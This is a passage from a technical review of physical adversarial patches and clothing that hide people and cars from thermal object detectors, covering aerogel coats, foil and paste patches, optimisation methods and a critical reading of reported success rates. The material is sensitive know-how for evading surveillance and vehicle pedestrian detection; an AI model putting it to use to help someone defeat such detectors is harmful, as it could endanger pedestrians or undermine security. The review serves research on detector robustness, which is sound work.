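In software, a 10 × 10 pattern lowered AP by 64.9% and a 20 × 20 pattern by 87.7%, but a 40 × 40 pattern lowered it by only 83.6%. If each cell of the 20 × 20 grid is split into four, the finer grid can show every pattern of the coarser one, so its best pattern cannot be worse. The program probably failed to find it. Chen and colleagues saw a similar decline when they went from 8 × 6 to 11 × 9 cells, which they attribute to local optima, patterns that no small change improves even though better ones exist.

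### Learning the shape and place of one patch

A grid of hundreds of cells takes a long time to build, so Wei and colleagues wanted a single piece of insulation. Their program starts with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel of M on the target's body, then minimises the detector's score plus several penalties. One penalty keeps the patch small, and another pushes intermediate values towards 1. A third falls as aggregation rises. A pixel's aggregation is high if its eight neighbours also belong to the patch.

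In software tests, optimizing the mask for the detector's score alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, but the mask had a fine texture like a QR code. Adding penalties on size and intermediate values lowered the ASR only to 99.6% and left a scatter of grains. Adding the aggregation term gathered the grains into a patch that someone could cut out, but lowered the ASR to 93.6%.

The aggregation term does not guarantee a single piece, because it depends only on each pixel's immediate surroundings. Two solid patches far apart would score almost as well as one. In practice, the size penalty and the smoothing that Wei and colleagues apply to the gradient also discourage stray fragments.

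The loss of six or seven percentage points is small partly because the program could tailor each patch to one image. A shape that suits one pose and position may not suit another. When the team moved the optimised shapes to random places on the same pedestrian, the ASR fell to 59.68%.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, adapted Wei and colleagues' method to a computer model of a car seen from all sides. The resulting shapes had an ASR of 14.97%, lower than the 18.26% for random shapes. Zhu and colleagues argue that requiring each patch to be in one piece leaves too few shapes to choose from. The change from one image to all viewing angles may explain as much of the failure, since the method was not designed for it.

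### Moving patches over a 3D model

Real patches curve around the body and disappear from view as the person turns, unlike a flat patch pasted into a photograph, which faces the camera directly. To account for this, a program can draw the target as a 3D model from many directions. A differentiable renderer, drawing software that also calculates how each change to the model alters the image, lets the program use gradients throughout.

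*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* applies this to clothing. The researchers photographed a person and a garment with a thermal camera and wrapped the images around 3D models. The pattern has 36 identical dark squares, each with two coordinates and an angle, so the program has only 108 numbers to optimise. It renders the person from all sides at distances of 2.5 to 5 metres, pastes the result into street images and adjusts the squares to minimise the detector's score.

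A spacing penalty encourages the squares to spread out, up to a limit, because overlapping squares waste material. The penalty raised the ASR in software from 72.66% to 86.38%, although a constraint like this would normally lower it. Since the penalty can't make better patterns available, it presumably steered the search away from poor ones. The main restriction is that all squares have the same size and shape, fixed before the search begins.

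For cars, Zhu and colleagues let the shape vary but needed outlines simple enough to cut from film. Their program deforms a 3D blob, projects it onto a plane and places the resulting silhouette on the car as a sticker. It adjusts the blob's control points, the angle of projection and the sticker's position to minimise the detector's score. To keep the outlines from developing spikes, it also minimises four measures of roughness, one of which grows as the blob departs from a sphere.

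Zhu and colleagues credit the method's success to the larger choice of solutions in three dimensions. But the blob's shadow is a flat outline, which a sufficiently flexible 2D curve could also trace. The blob more likely helps by making it easy to move from one usable shape to the next without separate rules against broken or self-crossing outlines.

A pattern computed on a 3D model also depends on the thermal photographs applied to the model's surface. The car's thermal surface came from images of one Mercedes model with its engine running, in which some panels were much warmer than others. On a different car, or on the same car after a cold night, the same stickers would have a different thermal background.

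### Evolutionary search

Gradient-based optimization requires access to the detector's internal parameters, and it suits quantities that vary continuously better than choices from a list. Evolutionary search needs only the detector's scores. It tests a population of designs, makes new ones from the most successful, and repeats the process.

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by a different group from the one that designed the insulating patch, uses particle swarm optimisation to arrange several warming or cooling blocks. Each candidate design moves partly towards its own best earlier version and partly towards the best design that any member of the swarm has found. The program chooses the blocks' shape, using a 3 × 3 grid like the one in the toy example, and where each block goes. It minimises the detector's score plus a penalty whenever the covered area grows. Wei and colleagues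 count about 4,000 times fewer adjustable values than in a free patch of 300 × 300 pixels.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* replaces the straight edges with curves. The program starts from a 6 × 6 grid, selects which cells to show and bends their edges. The middle control point of each edge can move only at right angles to that edge. It can move at most 0.45 of the grid spacing, because neighbouring curves could collide at 0.5. The swarm has 50 designs and runs for ten rounds.

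Most of the success seems to come from the type of pattern, and only about seven points from guiding the search. With the same curved blocks, random search reached an ASR of 55.41% in software and the swarm reached 62.42%. Random search still keeps the best of many attempts, so this comparison does not show how well an arbitrary set of blocks would do. More flexible curves did worse, at 39% to 47%. The paper attributes this to unstable bends and fragmented patches, but ten rounds may also have been too few for the larger set of shapes.

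Huang and colleagues divide the patch into rings and sectors and use an evolutionary program to choose a material for each part from their list of industrial materials, along with the patch's outline and position. Gradients would make little sense here because the list has no materials halfway between one entry and the next. The program has three goals: a low detection score in visible and infrared images, colours close to the background and a small area. With 60 designs in each of 80 generations, it evaluates roughly 4,800 candidates and keeps those that no other design beats on all three goals.

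These methods give up fine control. Chen and colleagues argue that simple blocks and curves are not complex enough to disturb a detector's deeper layers in a cluttered scene. But they concede that fine stripes and grids blur together at long range on low-resolution thermal cameras, so the detector would not receive some of that added complexity anyway.

### Averaging over thermal conditions

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is based on the random change t in the general problem. Researchers first used EOT in visible light. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* describes an example in which a network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle.

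Averaging over conditions can change which pattern a program chooses. Suppose pattern A gets a detector score of 0.1 when its cold cells are fully black and 0.9 when warm weather makes them slightly grey, while pattern B scores 0.4 in both cases. A program that assumes black cells would choose A, but one that averages over both cases would choose B, whose mean is 0.4 against A's 0.5. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, B hides the person in both cases and A in only one. At a threshold of 0.3, B never hides the person, but A still does when its cells are black. EOT lowers the average score, which does not necessarily raise the ASR.

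For thermal images, the program must vary the brightness of the patch and its surroundings, in addition to the angle, size and position it would vary for any kind of image. For the 3D clothing, it varied the grey level of the squares between 0 and 0.1, where 0 is black, and the grey level of the cloth by up to 0.3 in either direction. It also switched at random between four thermal surfaces for the garment, photographed by day and by night, indoors and outdoors. For the car stickers, random changes to the outline, position and grey level simulated cutting and placement errors and uneven temperature.

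Chen and colleagues adapt the strength of the changes to the image. They intend to add more noise and thermal drift in complex scenes and more blur for distant people, but their printed formula gives smaller values in those cases. Huang and colleagues give more weight in the average to scenes where the pattern fails. In simulation, this raised the overall ASR by about 15 percentage points over sampling all scenes equally.

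EOT prepares a pattern only for the conditions the designer includes. A grey level between 0 and 0.1 describes insulation on a cool day, but according to the 3D clothing paper, the pattern fades above about 30 °C. The paper's street backgrounds, from the FLIR collection, date from November to May, so they also leave out high summer. A wider range of grey levels would make the simulation more realistic, but the pattern would still fail in hot weather because no arrangement of squares works if the squares are invisible to the camera.

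Weather also changes the brightness of several surfaces together. On a hot afternoon the patch, the cloth and the road all warm up. A program that samples each brightness separately may combine a patch's winter brightness with a road's summer brightness, and so use some of its computing time on conditions that never occur.

### What a digital test can establish

A digital test can show that a detector has a weakness under a stated model of the material. For example, if the model allows 36 dark squares on a coat, the program might find an arrangement that usually makes the detector miss the wearer. A failed search shows much less, because a better program might have found a pattern that works. Software also makes fair comparisons easy, since it can draw a control pattern onto the same images. In the 3D clothing study, randomly placed squares reached an ASR of 38.19%, less than half that of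 the optimised ones.

Digital tests cannot establish that the material will look as the model assumes, and the patch's grey level is the simplest example. Both teams led by a Wei took this value from their own thermal images, and in *HOTCOLD Block* it was about 0.2 for the cooling material. *Thermal Topology Collapse* sets its cold patches to 0, the blackest value, although the real patches stay at about 24 °C. The outside of a coat can be cooler than that on a cold day, so the patches could appear brighter than the cloth. The pattern did work in that paper's filmed tests, with an ASR of 92.59%.

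Testing a pattern with the same model that produced it hides such errors. When Huang and colleagues removed the material model from their optimisation, the infrared ASR against YOLOv5 fell from 76.8% to 17.4%, which they take as proof that their physics matters. But they render the test images with the same emission-only formula. The result shows that patterns designed with the formula work in images rendered with it, and the drop would be much the same if the formula were wrong.

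Even a reasonable model can overstate a pattern's effect. The aerogel clothing lowered AP by 87.7% in software but by 64.6% on film, and a random pattern of the same material lowered it by 57.9% in software but by 28.3% on film. The software still ranked the two patterns correctly.

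## Experiments with insulating clothing

A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing has twice made clothing with patterns of aerogel and filmed people wearing it. In 2022, the researchers fixed aerogel blocks to the outside of the cloth in a computed two-level pattern. In 2026, they hid aerogel squares inside a coat and planned the layout on a 3D model. Both times, they also filmed people in a control garment with the same material arranged at random. The 2022 experiment included a second control garment that was insulated all over.

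### The 2022 garment

Zhu and colleagues covered the whole body so that a camera on any side would record part of the pattern. The table shows how far each garment lowered the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3, the detector they had computed the pattern for.

| Garment | Fall in AP on film |
|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 64.6% |
| Random pattern | 28.3% |
| Insulated all over | 22.8% |

The optimised garment lowered AP by 36 percentage points more than the random one, so more than half of its effect came from where the blocks were placed. The fully insulated garment lowered AP the least, although it used about twice as much aerogel as the optimised one.

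The random garment outperformed full insulation by only 5.5 points, a difference that a change of wearer or room might produce. The gap was much larger in simulation, where a random pattern lowered AP by 57.9% and a blank one by 30.1%. A random pattern therefore seems to help less in filmed tests than in simulation.

The garment was also hard to make. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the paper on the 2026 coat, seven people took 15 days to make it, and the blocks on the outside looked strange. Wei and colleagues, who wanted to show that their single insulating patch was simpler, put the production time at about ten hours for the clothing and half an hour for the patch. The two teams must have counted different steps. In a filmed comparison, Wei and colleagues found that the patch worked better than the clothing from directly in front, but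 they estimate that a person would need at least six patches to match the clothing's all-round effect.

### Why full insulation hides less

Insulation makes a body look cooler but doesn't remove it from the image. By the formula used earlier, a 5-millimetre layer of aerogel over skin at 33 °C would have an outer surface at about 25 °C in a room at 22 °C. A good thermal camera clearly shows this difference of about 3 °C between the clothing and the walls, and the wearer's face is warmer still. The camera therefore records the outline of a person with a dim body and a bright head.

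The detector's training images probably include many people in insulating clothing, since the FLIR street images were taken in the cooler months, when many pedestrians would have worn jackets. Jackets hold back body heat and give the torso a fairly even grey. Dark blocks with sharp edges on a warm torso must be rare in those images. Full insulation darkens the torso but leaves it smooth, while a pattern adds edges that the people in the training images don't have.

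This explanation is an inference, but several software tests fit it. Chen and colleagues' computed pattern had an attack success rate (ASR) 41% higher than that of a solid black patch of the same size, although the solid patch had more cold surface. When Wei and colleagues kept their patch in its optimised place but replaced its computed outline with squares, triangles and other simple shapes, the ASR fell from 93.60% to 54.16%.

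The designers of the 2026 coat provide more detailed evidence, because they varied both the number and size of its squares and computed a new layout each time. The total areas in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Squares | Width of each | Total area | ASR in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 cm | 144 cm² | 51.30% |
| 6 | 6 cm | 216 cm² | 22.38% |
| 12 | 6 cm | 432 cm² | 50.32% |
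| 36 | 6 cm | 1,296 cm² | 86.38% |
| 60 | 6 cm | 2,160 cm² | 83.73% |
| 36 | 12 cm | 5,184 cm² | 78.12% |

Thirty-six tiny squares of insulation hid the wearer as often as 12 larger ones with three times the total area, and more than twice as often as six larger ones. The tiny squares had the least cold surface of the three arrangements, so spreading the insulation over many places evidently matters more than using a lot of it.

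Adding insulation past a certain point lowered the ASR. The paper connects this decline with the weak effect of full insulation in 2022. This explanation is plausible for the larger squares, but with 60 squares the program could reproduce any layout of 36 by stacking the extra squares on top of others. The decline there must therefore come from an imperfect search, as with the finest grid in 2022, or from the penalty that pushes squares apart.

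Squares 12 centimetres wide restrict the choice of patterns. They would cover perhaps half the front of a coat, leaving less of the warm cloth exposed between them. Yet the attack success rate (ASR) was still 78.12%, so if it does collapse as coverage increases, it must do so closer to complete coverage, which the researchers did not test on the new coat.

### The 2026 coat

The finished coat has 12 squares on the front, 12 on the back and six on each side. The squares are on the inside, so it looks like an ordinary thin coat in visible light. The pattern still appears on an infrared camera, probably because the squares keep body heat from reaching parts of the cloth and the camera records those parts as cooler. If so, a thick or padded coat would even out the temperatures and weaken the pattern. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* instead attributes the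 visible pattern to infrared imaging penetrating the cloth, but most clothing is close to opaque at these wavelengths.

For the main test, eight volunteers wore the optimised coat, an ordinary coat and a coat with 36 randomly placed squares. They stood 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed camera and turned on the spot at a constant speed. The researchers recorded 100 videos, half of them indoors and half outdoors, and took three frames from each second. This gave 6,000 images, 2,000 for each kind of coat, and the researchers marked every person in them by hand. A person counted as hidden if YOLOv9 drew no matching box with a confidence score of at least 0.7.

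| Coat | Software | Film, indoors | Film, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random squares | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Optimised squares | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

In filmed tests, the optimised coat hid its wearer about three times as often as the random one, with a gap of about 54 percentage points both indoors and outdoors. Its success rate was only six to ten points lower on film than in software. The 2022 garment lost 23 points, but that figure is for average precision (AP), so the two aren't strictly comparable. The smaller loss somewhat supports designing on a 3D model.

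The ASR here includes people the detector would have missed anyway, but there were few of them, judging by the results for the ordinary coat. Excluding them would lower the optimised coat's ASR only to about 79% indoors and 75% outdoors.

The random coat is a good but imperfect control for the amount of material. Random squares can overlap, so they may insulate slightly less of the coat than the optimised squares, which the penalty keeps apart. The overlap can't explain much of the gap, because in software a coat with only 24 optimised squares still had an ASR of 72.18%. The researchers also seem to have made only one random coat, which might not be representative of random coats.

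A more serious omission is that the experiments did not include a coat with evenly spaced squares. In software, the penalty that spreads the squares out accounted for about 14 points of the optimised coat's success. Squares can be spaced evenly without using a detector, and such a coat might do much better than the random one. The film results therefore show that the layout matters, but not how much of the benefit depends on optimising against a detector.

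*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested aluminium film instead of aerogel, using footage of five volunteers. Against a thermal YOLOv11 detector, the optimised pattern had an attack success rate of 64.4%, compared with 9.7% for a random pattern and 11.6% for ordinary clothing. Random film had no visible benefit, whereas random aerogel roughly tripled the number of misses. With both materials, the optimised layout's success rate was more than 50 percentage points higher than the random one's.

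### Distance, heat, posture and wear

The researchers then varied one condition at a time, mostly with the optimised coat alone. At 5 metres, the coat's ASR stayed above 77% from every direction. It worked less well from the sides, where there are fewer squares, than from the front or back.

With the wearer facing the camera, the ASR was above 78% from 3 to 8 metres and then dropped quickly. The paper attributes the drop to blur in small images of the wearer. But even the drone camera in the earlier example would show a 6-centimetre square as more than four pixels wide at 10 metres, which should be enough to preserve the pattern. The drop may also be due to the design process, because the program optimised the layout for distances of 2.5 to 5 metres, and a wearer beyond 8 metres looked much smaller than any figure it had used. If that is the cause, the 8-metre limit applies to this coat and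 not to insulating patterns in general.

Hot weather is a firmer limit. The pattern fades in air above about 30 °C, when the aerogel layer in the earlier example would be only about 2 °C cooler than bare skin. The researchers mention this as a possible reason for the lower outdoor results but do not report a separate attack success rate for hot days.

Milder weather made little difference. The attack success rate (ASR) was 78.08% in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog, and between 75% and 77% on a city road, a hillside and a riverside. The sunny recordings were presumably made on a day well below 30 °C. Each figure is based on 1,200 images of people in the optimised coat. There is no comparable rate for an ordinary coat, so the fog itself may have caused some of the missed detections in foggy conditions.

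Posture had a larger effect, as the ASRs in this table show.

| Arms | Standing | Sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 81.06% | 77.51% |
| Lifted | 76.85% | 75.30% |
| Spread | 73.22% | 71.98% |
| Crossed | 60.79% | 56.19% |

Sitting lowered the ASR by only one to five points, but crossing the arms lowered it by more than 20 because the forearms covered squares on the chest. A bag held in front of the body would presumably do the same, and the paper lists heavy obstruction of the pattern as a limitation. The 3D model stood upright with its arms down, so the program did not select for layouts that also work in other postures.

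Over five hours of wear, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 83.17% to 77.83%. Slow warming of the aerogel is an unlikely cause, because a light layer reaches a steady temperature within minutes. Sweat, aerogel squares shifting inside the coat, or a change in the surroundings could all have contributed. A drop of about five points could also be partly due to chance.

### Transfer to other detectors

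All these results are for YOLOv9, the detector that the program used to compute the layout. To measure transfer, the researchers tested the same coat against nine other detectors. They then made a second coat, designed to lower the scores of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR at once. Deformable DETR is a transformer, a kind of network that can directly relate distant parts of an image. The table gives the ASRs for six of the nine other detectors. None of these six was used to design either coat.

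| Detector | First coat, software | First coat, film | Second coat, software | Second coat, film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 53.96% | 46.29% | 78.13% | 65.16% |
| YOLOv8 | 58.36% | 50.11% | 80.28% | 68.33% |
| YOLOv11 | 50.28% | 41.91% | 76.01% | 62.55% |
| Mask R-CNN | 43.36% | 39.22% | 72.57% | 68.04% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.06% | 31.06% | 70.35% | 59.73% |
| DINO | 26.27% | 18.55% | 70.49% | 57.29% |

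The first coat retained about half of its effect against other versions of YOLO but did badly against DINO, a transformer. On film, it hid its wearer from DINO in 18.55% of cases, a lower rate than the random coat's against YOLOv9. In software, its ASR against three other transformers was between 27% and 31%, below the 38.19% for random squares against YOLOv9. The paper gives no results for random squares against these other detectors, so the first coat may have been no better than a random one against transformers.

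The second coat's average ASR on film across the six detectors was 64%, compared with 38% for the first coat, and its rate against DINO was three times as high. These rates are so far above any result for random squares that the layout itself almost certainly transfers.

Still, none of the nine detectors is very different from the three used in the design. Three are other versions of YOLO, two (Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) build on Faster R-CNN, and four are transformers related to Deformable DETR. Someone hiding from an unknown detector can't be sure it belongs to one of these families.

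The researchers also retrained YOLOv9 on KAIST, a South Korean collection of street images, and tested it only in software. The ASR was 83.27%, close to the 86.38% for the FLIR images. However, they appear to have computed a new layout for each collection, so this result doesn't show that a single coat would work against a detector with unfamiliar training data.

Zhu and colleagues had also optimised their pattern against several detectors in 2022 to improve transfer. When Chen and colleagues later tested it against YOLOv5 in software, its attack success rate was only 15.78%, compared with 5.43% for a random patch. But Chen and colleagues confined it to the same small area as their own patch, while Zhu and colleagues had designed it to cover the body.

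### Eight volunteers at close range

Frames taken a third of a second apart are often nearly identical, so the 6,000 images provide less information than 6,000 independent ones would. If the 1,000 or so images behind the indoor ASR of 80.11% were independent, its standard error would be a little over one percentage point. But they show only eight people, and if the coat's success rate typically varied by 15 points from one wearer to another, the standard error would be about five points.

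Even that would not erase the 54-point gap between the optimised and random coats. The same volunteers also wore all three coats in the same positions, so differences in build should largely cancel out. Smaller differences, such as the three points between indoors and outdoors, are less certain. The published rates pool all the volunteers, and the 3D model was 1.75 metres tall, so it is unclear how well the layout works on children or people of very different build.

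The short distances are a bigger problem for applying the results. A range of 3 to 7 metres suits a camera above a doorway. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 7 metres in half a second, so its detector has to find a pedestrian much earlier, at distances where the coat's effect has faded or nobody has tested it. A person walking towards a surveillance camera also has to cross those longer distances first.

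Even when the ASR at close range is high, a detector can find the wearer at some point in a video. At an ASR of 80%, it detects the person in one image out of five. Ten seconds of video at three frames per second would therefore produce about six detections, enough to trigger a system that raises an alarm after one or two.

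## Experiments with small patches on people

A small patch is simpler to make than a patterned coat that surrounds the wearer, but it covers only part of the body and can go out of view when the person turns. Since 2022, researchers have filmed people wearing or holding patches in at least six studies. Each study reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% in some conditions, but the conditions range from a person 1 metre from a phone camera to one walking about 40 metres away.

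### One piece of insulation

Wei and colleagues, at Beihang University in Beijing, used a single piece of aerogel with a computed outline. On a thermal camera it appears as one dark, nearly uniform shape on the person's body. In the basic test, the person stood indoors, 4 metres from the camera and facing it. The team then changed one condition at a time and filmed each condition for 20 seconds, or about 200 frames. The confidence threshold was 0.5.

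| Condition | ASR on film |
|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 94.67% |
| Turned by 10° | 92.04% |
| Turned by 20° | 89.05% |
| Turned by 30° | 83.38% |
| 6 metres away | 77.25% |
| Sitting | 76.70% |
| Outdoors | 87.70% |

The paper's abstract claims an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% across different angles, distances, postures and scenes. The journal version, *Infrared Adversarial Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations in the Physical World* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2024), repeats the claim. Only the first two rows of the table support it, and the average across the seven conditions is 86%. Increasing the distance by 2 metres lowered the ASR by 17 percentage points.

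The lower rate for sitting is unsurprising, since the program computes each shape for one image of one person. In software, changing either the shape or the position cut the ASR to below 60%. But the team did not film a plain piece of aerogel for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the 94.67% came from the computed outline.

The same team also tested a patch on a car, using Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector for aerial images that draws tilted boxes. The detector missed the car in 696 of 750 video frames, or 92.8%. In an example image, it finds an unpatched car and misses the patched one beside it. The video covers several angles and distances, but it would last only 75 seconds at the frame rate of the pedestrian tests. The team also reports no miss rate for a plain patch. When Zhu and colleagues later adapted the method to a car seen from all sides, it did worse than random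 shapes in software tests. The 92.8% may therefore depend on the limited range of views.

### How far the score falls

A person counts as hidden once the detector's score drops below the threshold, even if it drops only slightly. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, rebuilt three earlier shape-based patches in software and measured the attack success rate at every threshold. One of them, a smooth-edged patch from another Beihang study, hid about 95% of people at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6. The aerogel patch's success also depended heavily on the threshold.

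The test was difficult for all the patches because it used about 120 pedestrians whom the detector recognised with the highest confidence. Still, anyone who runs a detector can lower its confidence threshold to detect more people, though this also causes more false alarms.

Yong and colleagues then made their own patch, a single piece of foil-covered fibreglass with a smooth computed outline. They filmed a person with the patch walking towards the camera, from 45 metres away to 15 metres away.

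| Distance | ASR at threshold 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

This patch worked better from far away, whereas most of the others in this section weaken with distance. Yong and colleagues explain that the detector picks up more detail at close range. A distant person also covers fewer pixels and probably has a lower detection score even without a patch, so a small drop is enough for the detector to miss them. In separate trials at 20 to 40 metres, the detector consistently found a companion without a patch. But there is no miss rate for an unpatched person on the long walk, so some of the misses at 35 to 45 metres may not be due to the patch.

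The team also varied conditions at a fixed distance of 20 metres. At a threshold of 0.5, the ASR ranged from 44% with a moving camera to 100% with the patch on the person's back. At 0.3, it ranged from 11% to 48%. In a night test at 10 °C, the ASR was 96% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.3. The patch evidently lowered many scores to between 0.3 and 0.5, so the person was still detected at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

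### Warming and cooling pastes

A separate team led from Wuhan University, also cited as Wei and colleagues, made HOTCOLD Block from warming and cooling pastes. The pastes appear on a thermal camera as plain bright or dark blocks, even under another garment.

The Wuhan team reports that the warming paste averages 53 °C for six hours and the cooling paste stays at 24 °C for four hours, but doesn't describe measuring them. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the same temperatures and times for its own pastes, so the figures may come from the packaging. Neither team reports how the attack success rate changed over those hours.

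HOTCOLD Block has unusually good controls for its software tests. The researchers compared the optimised blocks with randomly placed blocks, and with random blocks that they adjusted by hand so that none overlapped. The table shows three of their 42 combinations of block number and size. Each width is the width of the square grid in which the program draws a block, as a share of the person's height.

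| Blocks | Width | Random | Random, no overlap | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 17.8% | 23.9% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 14% | 36.1% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 16% | 64.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |

With four blocks of moderate size, optimising the layout clearly helped. With five or more blocks at the largest sizes, keeping them apart was usually enough, and using the detector's scores to place them added almost nothing. Spacing was not enough for smaller blocks. For example, seven blocks of 10% width had an attack success rate of 56.9% in the optimised layout and 25.7% in a random layout without overlap. The 2026 coat study did not make this comparison, but its squares were small, so these results give little reason to think that spacing alone explains the coat's success.

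For the filmed test, the team collected 112 images with a 160 × 120 pixel phone camera at distances of up to 4 metres. The ASR was over 90% at 1 and 2 metres and fell to about 34% farther away. At 1 metre, a camera with the 55° field of view assumed earlier covers only about a metre of the scene, so the detector was given images of only part of a person.

The researchers blame the decline on the camera's resolution. At 4 metres, one cell of a block's 3 × 3 grid would cover less than three pixels, so its outline would indeed be blurred. A higher-resolution camera might therefore have extended the range.

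Hu and colleagues used a better camera, with 352 × 264 pixels, and put blocks on the front, back and sides of the body. They filmed from seven directions at each of four distances between 3.8 and 8.6 metres. The ASR averaged 87% over the 28 combinations, but it varied erratically, from 100% in every direction at 3.8 metres to 40.8% in one direction at 5.4 metres.

The average precision (AP) results make these rates less impressive. With the person facing the camera at 3.8 metres, the ASR was 100%, yet AP was 58.7%. At 8.6 metres and 120°, AP was 100% although the ASR was 86.4%. AP can stay high despite a high ASR because it takes low-scoring boxes into account. In many images, the detector still drew boxes around the person, but their scores were too low to count as detections for the ASR. A lower threshold would probably have recovered many of them.

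Optimising the layout also contributed little in software tests. Across all the numbers and sizes of block that Hu and colleagues tried, the average attack success rate was only about four percentage points higher for optimised blocks than for random ones. The researchers did not film random blocks.

Hu and colleagues report that their blocks outperformed HOTCOLD Block in filmed tests, 93.0% to 64.8%. Their figures for HOTCOLD Block seem to come from its original paper, since that paper reports the same drop in AP. If so, the two tests used different cameras and distances, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

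### One pattern for everyone

Chengyin Hu, who led the work on infrared blocks, also led *Thermal Topology Collapse* in 2026. It presents the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), an arrangement of cooling patches with curved edges. The program computes one arrangement for all the people in a collection of images, rather than a new one for each wearer.

The researchers tested UPPA in software on nine detectors and five image collections. The average ASR ranged from 52.59% on M3FD, which contains varied weather, to 77.90% on MFNet, which has complex backgrounds. The type of detector mattered more than the collection. Two-stage detectors missed between 64% and 97% of people, while the two transformers missed between 13% and 72%.

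"Universal" has a narrow meaning in these tests, because the researchers computed a separate pattern for each pair of detector and image collection, 45 in all. To test whether patterns work elsewhere, they applied those computed on FLIR's older street images to the other four collections. Against YOLOX, a one-stage detector, the FLIR pattern had an ASR of 94.29% on LLVIP, a collection of night scenes, while the pattern computed for LLVIP had 53.47%. This 41-point gap shows that the search on LLVIP missed much better designs.

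The researchers also tested whether patterns transfer from one detector to another, but the published rates probably overstate how well they do. With a pattern computed against DETR, a transformer, the ASRs for three other detectors were exactly 80%, 85% and 90%, which match 16, 17 and 18 images out of 20. DETR's own ASR of 20.20% matches 20 of 99. The researchers therefore seem to have tested transfer only on images that had already fooled the original detector, as Hu and colleagues describe doing in their 2023 study. This selection would inflate the rates, because people who are easy to hide from one detector are likely to be easy to hide from another.

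The grey level of the patches made little difference. In software, black patches had an ASR of 62.42% and white ones 51.59%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from covering parts of the body with any foreign shape. That would help real cooling patches, whose grey level changes with the weather.

For the filmed test, the researchers put the patches inside a transparent raincoat to make the layout visible. They report that the patches stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours. The test used only one detector, YOLOv3, with a threshold of 0.5.

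| Distance | Images | ASR on film |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m | 23 | 100.00% |
| 5.6 m | 31 | 100.00% |
| 6.0 m | 37 | 100.00% |
| 6.6 m | 33 | 96.77% |
| 7.2 m | 37 | 96.55% |
| 7.8 m | 34 | 87.10% |
| 8.4 m | 37 | 85.29% |

The paper gives an overall ASR of 92.59%, although the seven rates average 95%. The researchers may have included other images in the total. A more important question is why the pattern did so much better on film than in software, where it hid only 62.42% of people from the same detector. In most other studies, patterns succeed less often in physical tests than in software. The software test included many people in street scenes, while the film shows posed people at a limited range of distances, who may have been easier to hide. Without film of a plain cooling patch or a random layout for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the pattern itself contributed to the 92.59%.

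### Foil patches in different scenes

Chen and colleagues designed AdvDyn as a patch for the upper body. In software, increasing the patch's relative size from 0.18 to 0.28 raised the ASR from 46.77% to 89.43%. Increasing its contrast, by changing it from close to the background's grey to black, had a slightly larger effect, raising the ASR by about 48 points. A grid of 8 × 6 cells had an ASR of 74.91%. A coarser 6 × 4 grid did about 7 points worse, and a finer 11 × 9 grid 18 points worse.

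The results also varied widely by detector.

| Detector | ASR in software |
|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 85.83% |
| SSD | 82.02% |
| YOLOv5 | 81.18% |
| YOLOv3 variant | 78.59% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.57% |
| DETR | 49.54% |
| YOLOv8 | 23.95% |

Chen and colleagues attribute YOLOv8's resistance to the way it combines features at several scales. That explanation is doubtful because YOLOv5 also does this, yet it missed more than three times as many people as YOLOv8. Whatever the cause, a pattern that works well against one version of YOLO can mostly fail against a later one.

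The abstract reports an ASR of 95.59% alongside a 60.51% fall in AP, but these figures come from different tests. AP fell by 60.51% on the FLIR images, where the ASR was 81.18%. The ASR of 95.59% was on the team's own collection of images, after they had adapted the patch to people's posture.

For the filmed tests, the team made the unpowered patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape. They recorded 24 indoor videos of 100 frames each, at distances of 2 to 8 metres and from three directions. The ASR averaged 94.45%, falling from 98.2% at 2 metres to 90.1% at 8 metres. This is a strong result for a threshold of 0.3, since the detector found 98.7% of people without patches in the same range of conditions.

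The same pattern did worse outdoors, especially in the city, so the team computed two more, one for places with vegetation and one for city streets. They also showed both on the powered patch of 24 cells.

| Patch and pattern | Indoors | Vegetation | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 94.45% | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Foil, field pattern | 93.26% | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Foil, urban pattern | 93.68% | 68.57% | 80.43% |
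| Powered, field pattern | not given | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Powered, urban pattern | not given | 68.63% | 56.25% |

Chen and colleagues do not report filming a control pattern, but the three foil patterns can serve as controls for one another because they use the same materials. In the city, the urban pattern beat the field pattern by 49 points. Unless one patch had much more foil than the other, the layout must explain most of that difference. Indoors, the three patterns were within about a point of each other, so that test offers no evidence that the layout matters.

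The abstract states that patches that switch between patterns reach an attack success rate of up to 91.55% in wilderness and urban settings. No rate in the table matches that figure. The closest is 91.18%, for an unpowered foil patch. The powered patch reached 82.35% among vegetation and 56.25% in the city, even with the right pattern for each setting.

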